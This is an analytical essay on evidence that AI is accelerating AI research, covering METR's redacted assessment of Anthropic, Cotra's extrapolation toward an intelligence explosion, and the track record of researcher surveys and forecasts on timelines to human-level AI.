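Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI finished with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public track this share, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute.

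Two measurements are too few to establish a trend. If the share keeps rising by 5 percentage points a month, it will reach 90% around September 2027, but an S-curve through the same two points reaches 90% around the end of 2026. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and the work is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. The share also depends on how the company counts work, since one decision about what to train next can matter more than a hundred routine jobs.

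OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028, according to *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026). It estimates that agents do three days' work for every day its researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). Google says its staff use AI, to different degrees, in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas, but such widespread use doesn't show how AI affects the speed of that work.

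People at OpenAI and Anthropic still choose the direction of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) contains some evidence about how long that might last. The company gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

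Anthropic tested models' judgement on 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's answer 51% of the time for the best model from November 2025, and 64% of the time for the best model from April 2026. The models are improving, but this doesn't show that they have better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had made a mistake. A second researcher might also have done better than the first.

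Anthropic argues that AI could speed up research a great deal even if it lacks good judgement about what to study. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This argument is good for the next year or two but weaker over a longer period, because researchers may run out of things to improve through routine work until somebody has another such idea.

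### Eight times the code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day to the company's codebase as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do this. But the company probably wouldn't have assigned anyone to the job for that long, so the fixes didn't save it four years of work.

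The count of lines is also rough. If engineers now produce eight times as much code and Claude writes exactly 80% of it, they would be writing 1.6 times as much by hand as they did before. Either Claude's share is well above 80% or the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who worked on the original time-horizon study, calculated what an eightfold increase would imply if the new code were as good as the old. (He was giving his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree.) He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI speeds up nothing else. In the simplest version of his model,

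research speed-up = 8^(1/2) = 2.8

This means that AI helps as much as if every researcher did everything 2.8 times as fast. The answer hardly depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which here measures how easily code can replace other kinds of research work. His formula gives:

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
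| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding as coding gets faster, so AI must have sped up coding a great deal for code output to rise eightfold. If code is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough. If code couldn't replace other work at all, code output could at most double, so Kwa thinks the eightfold increase rules out that case.

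The estimated speed-up changes little with σ, but it does depend on the quality of the code. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote an estimated 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (with a range of 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.8 reduces the research speed-up to about 2.1. If half of the remaining code adds almost nothing, the speed-up falls to about 1.5. Much of the new code may also go into Anthropic's products, which doesn't help its researchers train the next model. One programmer who replied to Kwa said that his team now tests product ideas faster but finds good ones about as often as before.

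Kwa allows for some of this and estimates that research speeds up by a factor of about 2.5. To convert this into a speed-up in AI progress, he cites a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which researchers' work has a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. If compute stayed the same, AI progress would be about 1.7 times as fast.

Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. The company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, considers it very unlikely that AI helped as much as quadrupling every employee's working hours would have. METR's 2025 trial also supports this doubt, because programmers in it misjudged how AI affected their speed.

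### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Counts of code and hours measure what goes into research, but how quickly the models improve is more important. METR tried to assess this from inside Anthropic and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

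Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is for *well-specified tasks*, which have clear instructions and a clear measure of success. METR called it highly uncertain.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they had risen before:

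| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR has two explanations for the low figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would mean that 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to standard tests less than other developers do, which would make the comparison with those developers misleading. Another weakness of the index is that Anthropic's models increasingly get nearly everything right on the tests it is based on.

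Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could conclude that progress jumped once, when Mythos arrived, and otherwise kept the same pace. The latest internal models, which outsiders can't test, raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that interpretation much harder to defend.

METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute, the simplest alternative explanation, didn't cause the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes probably contributed to the rise in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, progress without AI's contribution would be 1.2 times as fast as before.

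AI achieved this mostly by helping people. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is directly relevant to the argument about scarce chips, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

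### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. The removed material includes estimates of how quickly Anthropic's algorithms are improving, important intermediate measurements, and details of forecasts.

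METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR says that much of the hidden evidence can plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations are very uncertain about it. So the hidden evidence probably doesn't settle the question either, though METR found it more useful than what it could publish.

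The process had other problems. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between making models more capable and making them safe. One member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

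Readers can't check METR's conclusion as they could check an experiment, so they have to rely on the judgment of a well-informed team. That team is fairly credible, because according to Mowshowitz it hadn't expected substantial acceleration and so probably wasn't just confirming its own expectations. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Anthropic's warning threshold

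METR's estimate is relevant to Anthropic's safety rules, which include a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) summarises the threshold's two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the automation of research is the cause, rather than more compute or other inputs.

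Anthropic has come steadily closer to saying that AI has doubled the speed of its research. In April 2026 it described the effect as well short of a doubling. In August it wrote in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called that more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. By early November, Anthropic was telling potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the twofold threshold.

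METR had also criticised the company's previous risk report. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but said Anthropic's evidence didn't adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also said Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could speed up research considerably before it could do all of it.

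METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, agreed that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold already. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, believes Anthropic has now crossed it.

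The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the company's figure could be above or below 2. The difference between 1.9 and 2.1 would have little effect on the speed of a takeoff, which depends far more on whether the pace will keep rising.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra argues that it will probably rise further, because a doubling of AI progress requires a much larger research speed-up. She reasons as follows:

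1. If better software and more training compute each used to supply half of AI's progress, and only software has accelerated, software must now improve three times as fast (½ + 3 × ½ = 2). If software supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. She uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
2. If researchers and compute for experiments matter equally to software research, the research speed-up has to be the square of the software speed-up, which gives 4 to 9.
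3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, researchers need even more help just to maintain the pace, so she puts today's research speed-up at roughly 10.

A tenfold research speed-up is like giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day. This is much better than having ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times for the company's internal models.

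She then supposes that the effect compounds, because better AI speeds up researchers more and they build still better AI sooner. An extrapolation that she calls naive leads from this to superintelligence within a year. However, she also considers METR's report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years.

The first step is sound if the two sources of progress simply add up. The second depends on the weight given to compute. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, the square becomes a cube and research must speed up 8 to 27 times, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. A speed-up near the top of that range is hard to believe for systems that still can't do the most important work alone. If compute matters that much, AI has probably contributed less to the acceleration than METR guesses.

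The agreement with the staff's figure of 12 adds little support, because that figure is informal and Anthropic thought its staff's March estimate of 4 was too high.

### How much the compounding matters

METR's main measurement compares the average pace before and after October 2025. The ratio would be the same whether the pace had stepped up once and then held steady or was still rising. Cotra's extrapolation depends largely on the pace still rising, whereas a steady pace would mean a few years of very fast but otherwise ordinary progress.

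A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Take a year of progress at the old pace as the unit, and suppose that the pace doubles each time AI gains a certain number of these units. If Anthropic is now at twice the old pace, the next increases would take this long:

| Units of progress needed to double the pace | From 2 to 4 times | From 2 to 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | 7 months |
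| 2 | 9 months | 14 months |
| 4 | 17 months | 28 months |

Anthropic made about two units of progress in the past year while its pace roughly doubled, which would favor the middle row if AI caused the whole speedup. But the pace began to rise in late 2025, when METR thinks other causes were also at work. If those causes produced much of the initial rise, there are only a few months of evidence for AI's own effect, and the last row may be closer to the truth. Even that row could be too fast if chips run short.

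Cotra's third step also weakens her extrapolation. If researchers need increasing help to maintain the present pace, progress would slow again once the research speed-up levelled off at a factor of 10. The pace keeps rising only if AI improves faster than the remaining problems get harder, which is the condition *r* describes. Nothing METR was able to publish gives a value for *r*.

Evidence from outside Anthropic is mixed. If OpenAI's data are sound, the steep fall in its pretraining loss is a sign of acceleration there too, but nobody has published an estimate of how much AI contributed to that fall. OpenAI expects its overall progress to grow more slowly than its output of code and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

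A second measurement of the pace would help more than another extrapolation. In the middle row of the table, Anthropic would by about August 2027 be improving its models four times as fast as it did in 2024 and most of 2025. If the pace were still only about twice as fast by then, that would be strong evidence against rapid compounding. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations the same kind of access as its own risk assessors, so these evaluators should be able to check.

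## Surveys of researchers and the record of forecasts

Few people can see what happens inside Anthropic or OpenAI, but thousands publish AI research. Several groups have surveyed these researchers about when human-level AI will arrive and how quickly AI will improve after that. Enough time has passed to check the accuracy of some of their predictions.

### The first questionnaires

In 2011 Alexander Kruel, who wrote for the community blog LessWrong, began emailing questions to researchers. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, he interviewed 37 people, including Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Kruel asked when AI would match or beat people at programming, engineering, mathematics and science, even if it was better at some of these than others. The 20 people who gave full numerical answers had median dates of 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035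 for 50% and 2070 for 90%.

Kruel also asked about takeoff, specifically how likely an AI of professional human ability was to modify itself to a vastly superhuman level within hours, days or less than five years (*Interview series on risks from AI*). AI Impacts reports medians only for the question about dates. Kruel chose the people himself, so their answers are better evidence of what 20 individuals thought than of what the field thought.

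*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a larger survey from 2012 and 2013, in which 170 of the 549 people invited replied (31%). The survey defined human-level AI as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median date respondents gave for a 50% chance of reaching it was 2040. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching human level, and a 75% chance within 30 years.

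Müller and Bostrom's results depended on whom they invited. People from two conferences on artificial general intelligence gave a median date of 2040 and a 90% chance of superintelligence within 30 years. The most-cited AI authors gave 2050 and 50%. Walsh (2017) points out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that 72 of the 170 replies came from the first group and only 29 from the second. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, refused to answer and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents to find out whether they thought differently, but only three answered.

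### Three surveys by AI Impacts

AI Impacts, the group that studied jumps in past technologies, has run the longest series of surveys of AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of authors from two leading machine-learning conferences. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) repeated nearly all the questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which went to authors from six conferences and journals and paid $50 for a reply.

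These surveys defined human-level AI much more strictly than the earlier ones did, as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | Replies | What AI would have to do | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel, 2011–12 | 20 full answers from 37 people | Match people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2035 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 of 549 (31%) | Do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
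| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | Do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 of about 4,271 (17%) | The same | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 of 18,459 (15%) | The same | 2047 |

To calculate each date, the AI Impacts researchers fit a curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. The dates are therefore not medians in the ordinary sense. If three people put the chance of human-level AI by 2047 at 90%, 50% and 10%, the average is 50%, so the survey's date is 2047.

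The date barely moved in the six years to 2022. AI Impacts described the timeline as eight years shorter because the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six of those years had passed between the surveys. The date then moved 13 years earlier in a little over one year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) report a separate survey from 2019, which used a slightly different definition and got 2060. They also questioned some of the 2016 respondents again and found that their date had moved from 2062 to 2076, although with so few people this could be chance.

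### How much the wording matters

In 2023, AI Impacts asked half its respondents for the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. The two questions cover the same information, but the first group's answers put the date 17 years away and the second group's put it 34 years away.

Asking about jobs made a much bigger difference. Some respondents estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than humans. Their date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every *task*, although the two should be close because occupations are made up of tasks. For a third method, researchers estimated how far AI had come towards human level in their own area since they started working in it. Extending that progress at a steady rate gives a median of 19 years, according to the 2025 journal version by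 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

The 2016 answers also contradict each other. Respondents expected AI to do every task better than people in 45 years, but they didn't expect it to be able to replace AI researchers for 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had studied.

The 13-year shift is still informative because AI Impacts used the same wording in both years. But a change of wording can move the dates by more than 13 years, so the dates themselves are not informative. The same survey also produced dates of 2040, 2057 and 2116, which could equally well be quoted as the researchers' forecast instead of 2047.

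### What researchers expected after human-level AI

The answers about takeoff have hardly changed. This table gives the median answers, with Müller and Bostrom's similar question for comparison.

| Event after human-level AI | 2012–13 | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI far better than people within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI far better than people within 30 years | 75% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
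| Much faster technological progress within 2 years | – | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Much faster technological progress within 30 years | – | 80% | 80% | 80% |

AI Impacts also asked respondents how likely it was that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. According to this argument, if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. The median answer in all three surveys was "about even" (41–60%). Answers varied widely. In 2022, 46% of respondents put the chance at 40% or less and 33% put it above 60%. If each answer is counted as the middle of its range, the average rose only from about 43% in 2016 to 45% in 2022.

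A minority of researchers expected a fast takeoff, but few dismissed it. The 10% figure is hard to interpret because the question counted AI as vastly better than people if it was vastly cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that costs are falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, human-level AI would become about 170 times cheaper in two years, and the answer should be close to 100%. Most respondents were probably thinking only of greater ability.

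A bigger problem is that the two years begin only once AI can beat people at every task, including surgery and wiring a house. AI could take over AI research years earlier. An intelligence explosion might then be over by the time a robot could wire a house, in which case the surveys covered the wrong period.

### Newer panels

AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, and its *FAQ* said in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still treats the 2023 survey as the latest large one. It notes that the central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power are now in the 2030s.

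The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since the summer of 2025. In one early round, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public responded, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). The institute can ask the same people the same question again, as it did about AGI timelines for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), so changes in the answers are less likely to come from changes in who replied.

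The panel's best-known result, reported in *Introducing LEAP*, is that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI outdoes every human software engineer, independently develops cancer cures and does years of research in days or weeks. The experts gave a 28% chance to slow progress, in which AI is useful but doesn't transform society.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the institute asked experts what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario, but reported the answers as probabilities. Suppose one expert is sure that progress will be middling, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid. Both answer 23%, although only the second thinks rapid progress is possible. The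 criticism is sound, so the 23% should not be read as the chance of an AI that cures cancer by 2030.

METR asked more directly about acceleration in a pilot study, *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), with eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. They estimated the chance that AI progress would soon triple in pace, with two years bringing as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the medians as 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18% when they assumed that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Even then they thought a tripling unlikely, so they must have expected something other than a lack of research ability to hold progress back.

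METR's later estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before makes 8% look low. But a doubling at one company is well short of a tripling that lasts two years across the field.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies were.

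### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The best-known detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a small group that includes Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland. It describes AI that automates coding, then AI research, and then quickly becomes superintelligent. In December 2025 the group published the *AI Futures Model*, which predicts when AI will be able to do all coding and when it will be much better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. The new model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had.

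News reports treated this as a retreat. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that their own median dates had shifted gradually. It is fair to separate their own forecasts from the model's results, since a forecaster doesn't have to believe everything a model produces. But many readers took the 2027 date from the scenario's title, and the later model supported that date much less.

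The group moved its dates later largely because it had become less confident that AI would speed up research a lot before it could do all the coding. METR's assessment of Anthropic is evidence that AI can provide this early speedup, so this reason is weaker than it was in December 2025.

The model's 33 adjustable inputs let it represent many steps of a takeoff, but they also make its dates depend heavily on the user's choices, as Jaffe and Sherburn's adjustment of it showed. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes an alternative with eight inputs. Its median forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research in late 2032, and most of its simulations give 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. This suggests that dates in the early 2030s don't depend on every detail of the larger model, but the confirmation is limited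 because both models assume that computing power will keep growing and software will keep improving.

Earlier models gave later dates. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that in 2020 Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain and arrived at a median of 2050. Around 2000, Legg and the futurist Ray Kurzweil both predicted AGI in the late 2020s. Their forecasts now look better than they did for most of the time since, but it is too early to know whether they were right.

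### How past forecasts turned out

The errors go in both directions.

| Forecast | Made in | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, before 2000 | 1964 | Nobody has built one | Too fast |
| AI Impacts' respondents: high-school essays by 2026 | 2016 | Language models could write them by about 2023 | Too slow |
| AI Impacts' respondents: a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem by 2050 | 2023 | AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 | Too slow by 24 years |
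| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | March 2025 | Anthropic reported over 80% of its own code in May 2026 and over 90% in November | Too fast |

In October 2023, researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve problems like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. It took about three years. They also expected AI to need 19 years to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper. Müller and Bostrom's respondents also misjudged which method would matter. Only 40% listed neural networks among the approaches that might contribute most to human-level AI, while 48% listed cognitive science.

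Amodei's forecast was wrong even about his own company, which presumably adopts its models faster than most. The last figure in the table comes from *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a study that finds leading companies are close to letting AI do nearly all the practical work of AI research, which excludes choosing its direction. Amodei correctly predicted how coding would change but expected the change too soon.

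Researchers have probably been too optimistic about physical work. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 expected truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants to be automated later than those surveyed in 2016 did. The expected date for automating AI researchers moved earlier. Expected dates also moved later for 15 of 18 narrower tasks in the 2016 survey, which suggests that the 2016 respondents had expected progress on most of them too soon.

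This pattern matters more than the average error. The date when AI will do everything better than people depends on the tasks it masters last, many of which are physical, so a 24-year error about mathematics doesn't mean that the 2047 forecast is 24 years too late. But an intelligence explosion depends mainly on mathematics, programming and research, and the surveyed researchers badly underestimated AI at least in mathematics. Their dates for automating AI research therefore deserve little weight.

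Forecasts made one year ahead have done better. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI checked a survey of forecasts for that year and found that the median was mostly accurate on tests of AI research skills. Even a one-year forecast can look right or wrong depending on when it is checked, as Cotra's guess about time horizons did.

### Who answers and why

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 replied. If they put the chance of human-level AI by 2047 at 50% on average, and the other 85% would have said 30%, the average for everyone contacted would be 33%. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected this kind of bias, because researchers who weren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey.

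AI Impacts reasonably replies that its invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. Respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human AI also gave the same median chance of human extinction as everyone else, 5%. That comparison concerns only extinction, however, and doesn't show that people with long timelines were equally likely to respond.

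Some of the measured biases would make the overall forecast later rather than earlier. People who did their undergraduate studies in Asia replied 84% as often as average, and they expected human-level AI 11 years sooner than the rest. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) found that authors with more than 1,000 citations replied 69% as often as average, but in 2016 such authors did not give noticeably different dates.

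It is harder to correct for how people's jobs affect their forecasts. Staff at AI companies see unreleased models, so they may expect faster progress because they know more. They may also own shares that gain value when investors expect rapid progress, and many joined because they already expected it. Academics have reasons to doubt it, since few can afford to train a leading model and rapid progress at companies makes their work look less important. Each of these explanations is consistent with the gap Field and colleagues found.

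The same problem affects expert panels. In the Forecasting Research Institute's second round, 97 of the 277 experts worked at policy think tanks, and some of them probably chose to study AI because they thought it would soon matter a great deal. Superforecasters are less likely to have chosen their work for that reason, but they also know less about AI. When the two groups disagree, as they did in METR's pilot, we can't tell from the numbers whether the experts' self-selection or the superforecasters' more limited knowledge distorts the forecasts more.

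### What a signature can show

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki.

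In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz takes the letter as unmistakable proof that many employees expect automated research to accelerate soon, which goes further than the letter's text. The letter calls for preparations but not for a slowdown now. Someone who saw a 10% chance of an intelligence explosion could sign it as reasonably as someone who saw a 90% chance, because it can be sensible to prepare for an unlikely event.

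The signatures also aren't independent. Employees could see that their chief executives had signed, and we don't know how many colleagues read the letter and declined to sign. Signing put a company at little disadvantage, because the tools requested in the letter would apply to everyone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that no single company felt able to slow down alone. Delaying a profitable model alone would have been stronger evidence of what a company's leaders believed.

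The letter and Chan and colleagues' paper both show that insiders, too, worry about automated AI research. Hinton and Bengio wrote the paper with researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. The famous names are a reason to read it, but they don't make its forecast more likely to be right. The paper also gives its reasoning, so a reader who doubts an assumption, such as the value of λ, can change it and redo the calculation.
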